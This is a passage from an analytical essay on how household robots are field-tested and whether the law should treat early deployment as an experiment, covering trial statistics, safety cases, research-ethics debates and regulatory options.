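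Families who leave early can also distort the result. Parents whose child is frightened of the robot may return it in the first week, so the homes that finish the trial are those where it was already doing well. In the 2026 proposal *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando, a researcher at Panasonic, suggests using survival analysis to study the time until a robot fails seriously or someone withdraws it. Medical researchers use this method to include patients who leave a study before it ends. It works well when people leave for unrelated reasons, such as moving house. When they leave because of the robot, the company has to count the departure as a result, which will make its figures look worse.

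### Looking at the results too often

A company that watches its results every day can stop the trial when they look good. Suppose it compares a slower arm with the usual arm, and the two are equally safe. If it analyses the data once, at the end, it has a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there. If it checks ten times at equal intervals and stops as soon as it finds a difference, the chance rises to about 19%.

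Starting again after a bad result has a similar effect. A robot that injures someone every 8,000 hours on average has a 5% chance of getting through 24,000 hours without an injury. If the company runs the trial up to ten times, it has a 40% chance of getting a clean one to advertise.

A company can address this problem by deciding beforehand when to look at the data and requiring stronger evidence at each early look, as many drug trials do. It will then usually need somewhat more data to reach the same conclusion. These rules should not delay a stop after an injury, because a company may end a trial early for safety without claiming that it has proved anything.

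### Harm too rare to appear

Even in a perfectly run trial, the worst events usually won't happen. The company can instead count more frequent events, such as near misses, hard contacts and dropped objects, as California does with hard braking by self-driving cars.

The difficulty is knowing how these events relate to serious harm. Waymo's cars had much lower rates of both injury crashes and serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but the two reductions were not the same size. The reduction also depended on the kind of crash. Injury crashes were 96% lower at junctions, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% lower. A household robot could drop fewer cups after an update and still be more likely to trap a child's hand. To justify using near misses as a substitute for serious injuries, the company would need records from many robots over several years, which it won't have at release.

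Cars also have the advantage of a human baseline. Police and highway agencies have recorded crashes and miles for decades, so IIHS could compare Waymo's 50 million miles with 222 billion miles driven by humans. Hospitals count scalds, but there is no record of how many hours people spend near kettles, so a household robot's maker could report an injury rate without knowing whether it was better or worse than that of a person doing the same chores.

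### What a safety case adds

Engineers in other industries also have to show that certain failures are very rare. They can't do this by waiting for accidents, so they break the danger into parts that they can test separately. A safety case combines the results to support one claim, such as that the robot does not pose an unreasonable risk of scalding anyone.

For the kettle, the argument might begin with a hazard analysis, a systematic list of the ways the robot could spill something hot. Suppose tests with cold water show that the arm would hit a kettle once every 2,000 hours. The company then adds a separate sensor that stops the arm near anything hot, and the sensor fails once in 1,000 times. Together, these rates imply one spill every two million hours. A million robots would then cause two spills a day instead of 2,000.

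To show this rate directly, the company would need six million hours without a spill, or 250 trials like the one it has just finished. About 3,000 successful tests in a mock kitchen can show that the sensor fails less than once in 1,000 times, and those tests might take a few weeks.

The multiplication works only if the two failures are independent. If steam clouds a camera that both the arm and the sensor rely on, they will fail together, and the true rate could be close to one spill in 2,000 hours. An engineer has to look for shared causes like this in the design, because neither set of tests would reveal them.

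Memmesheimer and colleagues describe how existing standards grade robots' safety functions, such as a sensor-triggered stop, by how often they fail dangerously. The grade a function needs depends on how badly someone could be hurt, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. In one widely used standard, the second-highest grade means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers calculate this from the components' failure rates and any backup parts, since demonstrating it in homes would take 125 clean trials. But most of these standards, like the force limits for industrial robots, assume healthy adult workers, so a correct calculation of how often the electronics fail can still misjudge the risk to a two-year-old.

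Simulation can cover situations that are too dangerous or too rare to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about crashes that human drivers have, but it doesn't cover the mistakes that only software makes, such as dragging a pedestrian while trying to pull over.

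The field trial then tests the assumptions behind the rest of the argument. A month without events adds only a little support to a safety case, but one event can overturn it. If the safety case relies on the sensor to keep the arm away from a hot kettle, the near miss on the twelfth day disproves that assumption, even though nobody was hurt. The company doesn't need 24,000 hours or any statistics to learn this.

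The reliability of a safety case depends on the people who check it. The California DMV asks manufacturers to describe how their evidence supports the case, but doesn't require them to submit all of it because it may be "highly technical and voluminous". The DMV also accepts different methods because it recognises that automated driving has no single overall safety standard. These choices are practical, but officials may see the company's reasoning without all the data behind it.

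### The setting in which the claim holds

Every safety case applies to a stated setting. For self-driving cars, engineers call this the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather in which the car may drive itself. Ando proposes a broader version for robots, the "site envelope", which also includes the working routines around the robot and the limits of what its software can interpret. A hospital delivery robot can be inside its mapped area but outside its envelope if the lifts are overcrowded or the staff have changed how they work.

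The household robot's safety case might cover flats on one floor, with nothing hot within reach and an operator on call. It would not cover a customer with stairs, or the original customers if they had a baby. Ando argues that a robot should detect when it is outside the conditions its safety case covers and then slow down, hand over to a person or stop. This is hard because the neural networks that control many new robots can be wrong with high confidence. The company could enforce some limits without relying on the robot, for example by asking customers about stairs before delivery.

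### Capability evidence and deployment evidence

Robot makers usually publish success rates, such as the share of shirts a robot folds correctly. Ando calls this capability evidence and argues that it can't show whether a robot is ready for use. For that, a company needs deployment evidence, including how long the robot takes to install, how often people have to rescue it, whether updates break anything and who investigates after an accident.

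The distinction is useful because a robot can perform well and still need frequent help from an engineer. Sunday's success rate of more than 99% at folding laundry would be the same whether an engineer visited each home once or every morning. Ando gives the example of a robot that rarely collides with anything but needs a trained engineer to keep restarting it. If nobody records the engineer's work, buyers will discover that the robot depends on it only after the engineer has left.

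Ando also opposes averaging everything into a single score, because a robot that folds perfectly but can't be updated safely might still get a respectable result. Under the proposal, a robot has to reach a minimum level in safety, security, governance, updates and awareness of its site envelope, and excellent folding can't make up for falling short in any of these. Cost and maintenance, however, can be weighed against other strengths.

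The most practical part is a one-page card to accompany published results. It would list the type of robot, the site, the number of trials, the human interventions and the setup effort, with "not measured" written wherever the researchers have no data. A laboratory could fill it in without running extra tests. For the 200-home trial, the card would show the operator's takeovers next to the 24,000 hours, and "not measured" for anything beyond 30 days.

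The proposal has no large-scale validation yet and sets no thresholds for any particular use. Ando accepts this and suggests a test: if robots that score well at the start of a pilot don't need fewer interventions later, the measures are wrong and should change. Until someone has run that test, the card is better for exposing gaps than for approving a robot.

### A demonstration, a pilot and a preregistered trial

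The same household robot could appear in a demonstration video, a pilot, or a preregistered trial, whose plan the company publishes before the first robot arrives.

| | Demonstration | Pilot | Preregistered trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question it can answer | Can the robot do this task at all? | What goes wrong in people's homes? | Does this version meet a limit set beforehand, in homes like these? |
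| Homes | One, which the company prepares | Volunteers | Chosen by a rule in the plan |
| Software | Whatever worked | Changes throughout | Fixed, or changed only as the plan allows |
| What counts as a failure | The company can film it again | Engineers decide as they go | Defined in the plan |
| What outsiders see | The best attempt | What the company chooses to publish | All the results, if the company keeps its promise |

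A demonstration, such as the first genuine video of a robot folding a fitted sheet, shows that a task is possible. But the video may show the only success in fifty attempts, and it can't show how the robot fails. Brooks's estimate of how long robots take to mature includes the years engineers need to find a machine's limitations as well as to make it reliable.

A pilot is the best of the three for finding faults, because the engineers can follow up whatever surprises them and change the robot the next day. That freedom also makes the pilot's final numbers hard to interpret. A company that wants to find faults and also get clear results could run a pilot first, then freeze the software and run a preregistered trial in new homes.

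Memmesheimer and colleagues tested two cleaning robots and a library assistant, with a panel that set pass and fail criteria before each evaluation and refined them between phases. The panel found that few of the numbers could be compared across the three robots. It recommended a shared procedure for choosing measures instead of a fixed list, with safety always included. Under such a procedure, a company testing a household robot would write down its own limit on spills but couldn't leave spills out.

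A preregistered trial can still be too small to detect a real improvement in safety. In the protocol version of the 200-home trial, the homes with the usual arm and those with the slower arm each provide 12,000 hours. If the usual arm causes a spill every 2,000 hours and the slower arm halves that rate, the company can expect about six spills with the usual arm and three with the slower one. If the arms were equally safe, nine spills would still split at least that unevenly about half the time. For a good chance of detecting the improvement, the company would need roughly eight times as many hours in each group.

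The trial could still answer questions about common events. If the usual group bumps into furniture once every 100 hours, the two groups would record about 120 and 60 bumps, a clear difference. A sensible trial designer would therefore make bumps or near misses the main outcome and state in advance that the trial is too small to compare injuries.

### What calling the trial an experiment would change

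If the company has to treat its trial as an experiment in the narrow sense, it must state a question before it sees any results. It can't switch from counting injuries to counting folded shirts after someone has been hurt. It also needs a stopping rule, so that nobody can extend the trial until the figures improve or end it when they happen to look good.

Publishing failures may be the most valuable addition, because it lets everyone else learn from them. Suppose 20 companies each test a robot that injures someone about once every 8,000 hours, and each runs a trial of 24,000 hours. On average, one company will have no injuries. If only that company publishes, the public will see a perfect record for a type of robot that has hurt about 60 people. If all 20 publish, buyers and regulators will have 480,000 hours of data and a fairly accurate injury rate.

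IIHS could calculate a crash rate for only one robotaxi company, Waymo, because the others in its study had to report their crashes but not their mileage, and did not publish their mileage voluntarily. California's new rules require mileage data, which should allow similar comparisons for other companies there.

A company could do all of these things without calling the deployment an experiment, and the label alone wouldn't make it do any of them. A better plan also can't make up for too few hours of operation. To rule out more than one injury per million hours, the company would need three million hours without an injury, or 25,000 homes using a robot four hours a day for 30 days. Even then, a million robots used that much could injure four people a day, and a trial with 25,000 paying households would be hard to distinguish from a release.

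## Should the law define early deployment as an experiment?

If a company can rule out rare injuries only by putting robots in tens of thousands of homes, it will learn how often those injuries happen from what happens to its early customers. The law could recognise this by treating early sales as an experiment.

Under the proposal, every use of a system among the public counts as an experiment until someone can judge its risks from experience, and whoever introduces the system has an experimenter's duties. Those duties are to contain the risks, expand in stages, tell people what is happening, submit the plan to an independent reviewer, publish the results and compensate anyone hurt. The definition would apply whatever the company called its trial, whether or not anyone paid, and whether or not the company kept records. It would cover the 200-home trial and probably at least the first year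 of sales after it, because 24,000 hours is too little experience to judge the risk of a serious injury.

### The argument for the definition

The case for the proposal has six steps:

1. When a new kind of robot first enters people's homes, nobody has enough operating experience to judge its risks.
2. Laboratory tests and predictions can't reveal all of those risks, so some will appear only in use.
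3. The first people to live with the robot therefore face dangers that later users will know about, partly because of what happened to the first ones.
4. Anyone who exposes people to risks from which others will learn owes them the protections that research subjects get.
5. Those protections shouldn't depend on whether the person imposing the risk planned to learn anything.
6. The law should therefore attach the protections to early use itself.

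Steps 1 to 3 are fairly secure. In a passage that van de Poel quotes, a European expert group on science and governance wrote in 2007 that "we are in an unavoidably experimental state". The group added that serious ethical and social issues arise if citizens routinely become subjects in experiments that nobody calls experiments.

Step 4 is more doubtful, because a customer is not much like a research subject. A volunteer in a drug trial may take a risk entirely for the benefit of future patients, while the buyer of a household robot benefits directly by having the laundry done. The neighbour's child is more like a research subject, because the child is exposed to the robot and gets nothing from it.

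Most of the disagreement, though, should be about step 5. If we reject it, a company can reduce its duties by deleting its logs. If we accept it, the duties have little to do with experimenting. They arise because the company has exposed people to an unfamiliar danger, and lawmakers could impose them for that reason without using the word "experiment".

### Why regulate universities and not companies?

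University researchers often need an ethics committee's approval before they try a robot on people, while a company running the same trial with its own money usually does not. Mollen considers four differences that might justify this unequal treatment and argues that none of them does.

The first reason to define early deployment as an experiment is the harm it can cause. An interview study may need ethics approval even if the worst likely outcome is embarrassment, but no ethics committee had to approve the trial in which Uber's test car killed a pedestrian. This gap in oversight also extends to public bodies. In 2020 Amnesty International called on the Dutch government to end police experiments that used algorithms to predict crime, citing human rights abuses.

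The setting and the goal don't justify the difference either. Universities and companies both run trials in streets and homes, and both may want to build a commercial product or solve a social problem.

That leaves the researcher's professional role. University scientists depend on public trust and often on public money, so perhaps they owe the public more than companies do. Mollen replies that companies need trust too, and that those testing on public roads rely on infrastructure the public paid for. But he concedes that this part of his argument is somewhat inconclusive.

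He also objects to the gap on practical grounds, because it encourages regulatory arbitrage. A project with a university partner and a company partner can give the sensitive part to whichever one faces no review.

These are good arguments for consistency, but they could equally support relaxing the rules for universities. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann has made the same point about research on social media users. Mollen prefers stricter rules for companies, though he leaves it to others to argue for them. He also compares two kinds of research, so his argument supports reviewing a company's trial when a university would need approval for the same one, but it doesn't show that ordinary early sales are research.

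### The Facebook emotion study

A well-known case shows how a joint project can avoid review. From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds, the stream of friends' posts on the site's main page. It left out some posts containing positive words for one group of users and some containing negative words for another. The researchers used software to count emotional words in about three million posts by these users. Puschmann and Bozdag (2014) report in *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* that people's moods did spread through the site, but the effect was quite small.

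None of the users knew they were taking part. Facebook relied on its terms of service, which mentioned research to improve the site, but experts disagreed about whether that covered such a study. The researchers defended the study by saying that the missing posts were still visible on friends' own pages and that no person had read anyone's posts. After the paper came out in June 2014, some users wrote about their own depression and said they worried about what such experiments might do to them.

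Researchers from Facebook, Cornell and another university wrote the paper. According to Mollen, Cornell's review board decided that no review was necessary because Facebook had collected the data independently, before Cornell's researchers became involved. The journal's editor, however, said that the board had approved the research. If Mollen's account is right, the board considered only the analysis of existing data, and nobody outside Facebook reviewed the decision to alter people's feeds. He doesn't accuse the Cornell researchers of trying to avoid review, but he points out that others could use the same arrangement to avoid it deliberately.

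A robot company could easily do so by running the 200-home trial on its own, then giving the recordings to a university laboratory that wants to study how children behave around robots. By the same reasoning, the university's board would treat the laboratory's work as a study of existing data, and any accident during the trial, such as the kettle falling, would already have happened.

The proposed definition might not have covered the Facebook study. By 2012 the site was almost eight years old and had hundreds of millions of users, so a regulator judging by operating experience would probably have called it familiar. But earlier studies had disagreed about whether the News Feed made people unhappy, so its effect on mood was arguably still unknown. On that reading, the definition would have covered everyone's News Feed every day, not just the feeds altered during one week in January. A simpler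 rule, that research on people needs review whoever pays for it, would have covered the study directly.

### What the word leaves unexplained

Mollen thinks the problem with these trials is coupling, not that they are experiments. People disagree about what an experiment is, and even if they agreed on a definition that covered every case, being an experiment would not in itself be ethically interesting, because many experiments are harmless.

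He also argues that existing research norms fit such trials poorly, because researchers often can't identify their subjects. Anyone who applied these norms strictly would have to forbid many street trials, redesign them, or find a strong reason to exempt them.

So a law that simply declared early deployment an experiment, and left the existing research rules to apply, could make a delivery robot's first trip illegal. Legislators would have to write new duties, and those duties would then provide most of the protection. Mollen suggests that governments could enforce them by making access to public space depend on meeting certain conditions, much as the EU makes its conditions for real-world testing part of the route to market. That could work for delivery robots, but it wouldn't cover trials in private kitchens.

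### Why should research face stricter rules?

A scientist who wants to interview people may need a committee's approval, while a journalist who asks them the same questions does not. Hansson asks what, if anything, justifies stricter demands on an activity because it is research, and calls this the boundary problem of research ethics. *The exceptional ethics of the investigator-subject relationship* (2010) similarly objects that nobody would think of applying research rules to employers and employees, although their relationship seems to be like that of investigators and subjects in every way that matters ethically. If critics like these are right, defining early deployment as an experiment would extend a system that is already hard to justify.

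Wilson and Hunter (2010), in *Research Exceptionalism*, agree that the usual reasons for treating research more strictly fail, but they offer three others. Research typically imposes risks on people who don't benefit from it. It also depends on public trust, and its moral decisions are so complex that a committee's judgment works better than a fixed rule.

The first reason applies to the neighbour's child and the cleaner, but hardly to the buyer. The second applies to robots to some extent, since one bad accident could turn people against every company's machines. The third seems the most useful here, because it helps show when a committee is worth having. Wilson and Hunter remark that driving probably needs fairly strict regulation but doesn't need "driving ethics committees". People have driven for more than a century, so legislators know enough to write speed limits. Nobody yet knows enough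 to write equivalent rules for a robot that works around toddlers, so for now it makes sense for a few people to examine each trial individually.

That is an argument for temporary review of unfamiliar dangers. It gives no support to sending every new product to a committee.

### Michelle Meyer and the A/B illusion

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer worries instead that people object to A/B tests of things they would accept untested. *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (Meyer, 2015) describes a chief executive who wonders whether employees would save more for retirement if a letter told them what colleagues their age were saving. She could send the letter to everyone or to no one, and few people would complain. If she sends it to a random half to find out whether it works, employees may feel she has experimented on them. Meyer calls this the A/B illusion, because either option would have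 been acceptable if applied to everyone.

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies that looked for this reaction in 5,873 people. Each person read about a decision to adopt policy A, adopt policy B, or run an experiment comparing them, and rated how appropriate the decision was. In a case about the design of self-driving cars, 28% objected to the experiment, while 11.5% and 19% objected to the two policies. In the four experiments where the researchers analysed people's comments, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had told or asked the people affected. Fewer than 1% said this about an untested policy, although nobody had asked the people affected in that case either.

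Other researchers dispute how general the effect is. In 2023 Nina Mazar and colleagues repeated one of the original studies and got the same result, but six altered versions did not consistently show it. They concluded that the aversion was neither generalisable nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the altered versions changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which change mattered. The reaction seems to be real in some settings, but its limits are unclear.

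Governments may have similar incentives. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian agencies found it easier to introduce large-scale programmes with uncertain effects than to phase them in so that researchers could study them.

If the law covered only planned experiments, the company in the 200-home trial could guess whether the usual arm or the slower one was better and give it to every home without review. But it would have to go to a committee if it gave each arm to half the homes to see which spilled less.

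This is a serious objection to regulating only planned experiments, but it supports the proposed definition, which would give both companies the same duties. Meyer and her co-author Christopher Chabris use the word "experiment" in much the same way. In an excerpt in The Living Library's *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, they write that companies "experiment" on people whenever they introduce a product without knowing its consequences.

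Meyer's argument is also limited to low-risk tests whose subjects stand to benefit from the results, and where asking for consent would spoil those results. A robot near boiling water isn't low-risk. The company could tell the families about the comparison without revealing which group they were in, so asking for consent need not spoil the results. Meyer also explicitly excludes passers-by with no continuing relationship with the company, who would include most visitors.

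For dangerous products, *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (Meyer, 2015) accepts something close to the proposal. Meyer notes that society already requires small trials of new drugs and medical devices before general use, and she thinks this is probably a good idea for some other innovations. But she says that requiring evidence in advance for the great majority of new products and practices is not feasible.

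### Could the label help the company?

A company might welcome the word "experiment" if it made accidents easier to excuse. If a household robot burned someone, a spokesman could say that the robot was experimental, that the family knew this, and that the engineers had learned a great deal.

This excuse would carry little weight in a court applying ordinary liability rules. But the definition could help the company if it relied on the EU's defence for undiscoverable defects. Its lawyers would cite an official finding that nobody can yet judge the robot's risks from experience. That finding would not prove that the defect was undiscoverable, because laboratory tests might have revealed it, but it could support their case. A law that adopted the definition should therefore remove this defence during the experimental period.

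People also worry that a company could keep its product in a permanent trial. Companies have a reason to prolong testing under the EU AI Act, up to the Act's time limit, because it postpones the duties of market entry. The proposed definition, however, only adds duties, so most companies would try to leave the experimental period as early as they could. The law would then need an outside body to decide when a company had enough experience.

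A poorly chosen threshold could cause harm. Suppose the experimental period ended after three million hours without a serious injury. With each robot working four hours a day, a company would need more than ten years with 200 robots but only 75 days with 10,000. The company could therefore end the period sooner by putting more robots into homes, even though the rule is meant to encourage caution. To avoid this, the authority would have to limit the number of robots in each stage and count the hours for each stage separately.

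### The cost of waiting

Review takes time, and the delay can hurt people if the new system is safer than what it replaces. Waymo's figures imply about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have had. If a six-month review kept a fleet that drives two million miles a week off the road, and people drove those miles instead, they would have about 160 more injury crashes than the fleet.

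Reviewing fleets at the beginning, while they are small, doesn't necessarily keep the loss from delay small. If a six-month delay also postpones every later stage, the eventual loss is six months of the full-sized fleet's benefits. A better reply to the objection about delay is that nobody knew in 2020 how safe Waymo's cars would be. The reviewer has to apply the same procedure to companies whose cars will prove better than human drivers and to those whose cars will prove worse. Launching too early can also cause delay, as Cruise found when California suspended its driverless permits.

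There isn't yet any evidence that the household robot prevents injuries. It might save an older customer from falling on the stairs with a laundry basket, but a company that relies on this benefit should have to measure it.

The direct cost of review is modest. Wilson and Hunter cite a 2008 estimate of £800 for a British ethics committee to consider an application and £850 for a researcher to prepare it, which is about £8 per home for 200 homes. Delays would be a much bigger problem than the fees if the company had to apply again for every software update. The committee should therefore approve a procedure for updates in advance and review individually only the updates that change what the robot may do. A deadline would also help, like the 30 days that the AI Act gives authorities.

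Review can also fail. Meyer, who supports independent review of research done without consent, warns that American boards almost never check whether researchers follow the approved plan, and that even a board of scrupulous people couldn't stop a truly bad actor. American boards must have a member who is not a scientist and one from outside the institution, but a single person often fills both roles. A board for the 200-home trial should have several outsiders, including a parent and somebody who cleans other people's homes, and the power to inspect the company's logs.

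### Four ways to write the law

Legislators have at least four options, including the proposed definition. The options differ in whom they would protect in the 200-home trial and in how a company could get around them.

| Option | Who gains protection | Who bears the cost | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All early deployment is an experiment | Families, visitors and workers, during the trial and early sales | The company, and buyers who wait longer or pay more | Describe the robot as an old product with small changes |
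| A trial is either a test or a deployment, with a permit in between | People exposed during the test stage, and later customers, who get a robot that has passed it | The company, which earns nothing while testing, and the permit office | Charge for something else, or stay in testing |
| A trial can be a deployment and an experiment at once | Families, both as customers and as research subjects | The company, which has to satisfy two authorities | Keep no records, or have somebody else do the study |
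| Duties depend on exposure and uncertainty, whatever the trial is called | Anyone the robot could hurt | The company, and the authority that has to set the thresholds | Divide the trial into small ones, or understate who is nearby |

If the law defines all early deployment as an experiment, a company has to submit its plan to a committee before the first robot arrives, and it still has an experimenter's duties when it begins general sales. This is the simplest option to explain, and a company can't escape it by neglecting to learn from the deployment. But it puts very different dangers in one category. A robot that folds shirts in an empty room would have the same status as one that carries hot soup past a toddler. Companies would also argue about what counts as the same technology. A maker of robot vacuum cleaners might add an arm and claim twenty years of experience, even though none of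 it involved lifting objects.

Keeping tests and deployments separate would follow California's approach to cars. The company could not charge the 200 households during the test stage, and it would need a permit before it sold the service. This would give an official a clear point at which to refuse. But once the company had its permit, the special duties of testing would end, even though it would still know nothing about what happens when people live with the robot for five years. The company could also get around the ban on charging by lending the robot for free to anyone who bought an expensive monthly supply of detergent, so the law would have to ban indirect payments too, as California does.

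Under the third option, the families would have rights both as customers, such as refunds, and as research subjects, such as leaving the study without a penalty. This option describes the trial most accurately, and the Common Rule already allows for it. The two sets of rules could conflict, however. After the kettle falls, a product-safety authority might want the arm corrected immediately, while the approved study plan requires the arm to stay the same. The law should put the correction first and let the company amend the plan afterwards.

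The bigger problem is that the trial counts as an experiment only if somebody is trying to learn from it. A company that deletes its robots' logs every night would have only a seller's duties, so companies would have an incentive not to learn from their trials, as Meyer warns. Legislators could remove much of that incentive by requiring every company to record injuries and near misses during early deployment. The Facebook study also suggests a rule that a company and its research partners should count as one project, so that at least one reviewer sees all of it.

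The last option replaces the labels with duties that depend on how many people the robot could hurt, how badly, and whether they could avoid it. The duties also depend on how much operating experience there is with the task in that kind of place. In the 200-home trial, folding laundry in an empty room would require little more than a notice and an accident log. Kitchen work with nothing hot nearby might also require insurance and prompt reports to an authority. An independent committee would have to approve the plan before the robot could work near boiling water in a home with children. The duties would decrease as experience accumulated and increase again after a major update.

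This option protects the neighbour's child best, because it includes her even if she is not a customer, a research subject or somebody whose data the company uses. It would also cover software agents that can reach strangers during a test, as OpenAI's did in 2026. The same reasons support this option and step 5 of the argument for the definition, since an unfamiliar danger matters even if nobody hopes to learn from it.

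The difficulty is deciding who falls on which side of a threshold. Wilson and Hunter raise the possibility that problematic research is so hard to tell from harmless research that it would be better to send everything to a committee. For robots, an authority could do much of the sorting with a short form covering weight, speed, heat, children and remote operation. It would have to add together a company's trials, so that ten trials of 20 homes counted as one of 200, and treat missing evidence as uncertainty. Otherwise a company could limit its duties by never finding out how often children come near the robot.

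Duties that depend on exposure and uncertainty are therefore a better basis for the law than the proposed definition, and they would include most of what its supporters want. Research law should still apply when a company studies people, so part of the third option would remain. Customers understand the word "experiment" as a warning, which is an advantage that thresholds lack. *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments* reports that a sizable share of the public doesn't know that such experiments take place, and that some people would consistently prefer to stay out of them. A compulsory notice on the robot and at the front door would warn people that the robot is still under test, without making every early sale legally an experiment.

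Thresholds take years to write, however, and companies are already putting robots into homes. A legislature that can't agree on thresholds soon could adopt the definition as a temporary measure, limited to machines that can seriously injure someone. The definition would cover some robots that hardly need it, but a company could seek an exemption by presenting evidence that its robot is harmless.
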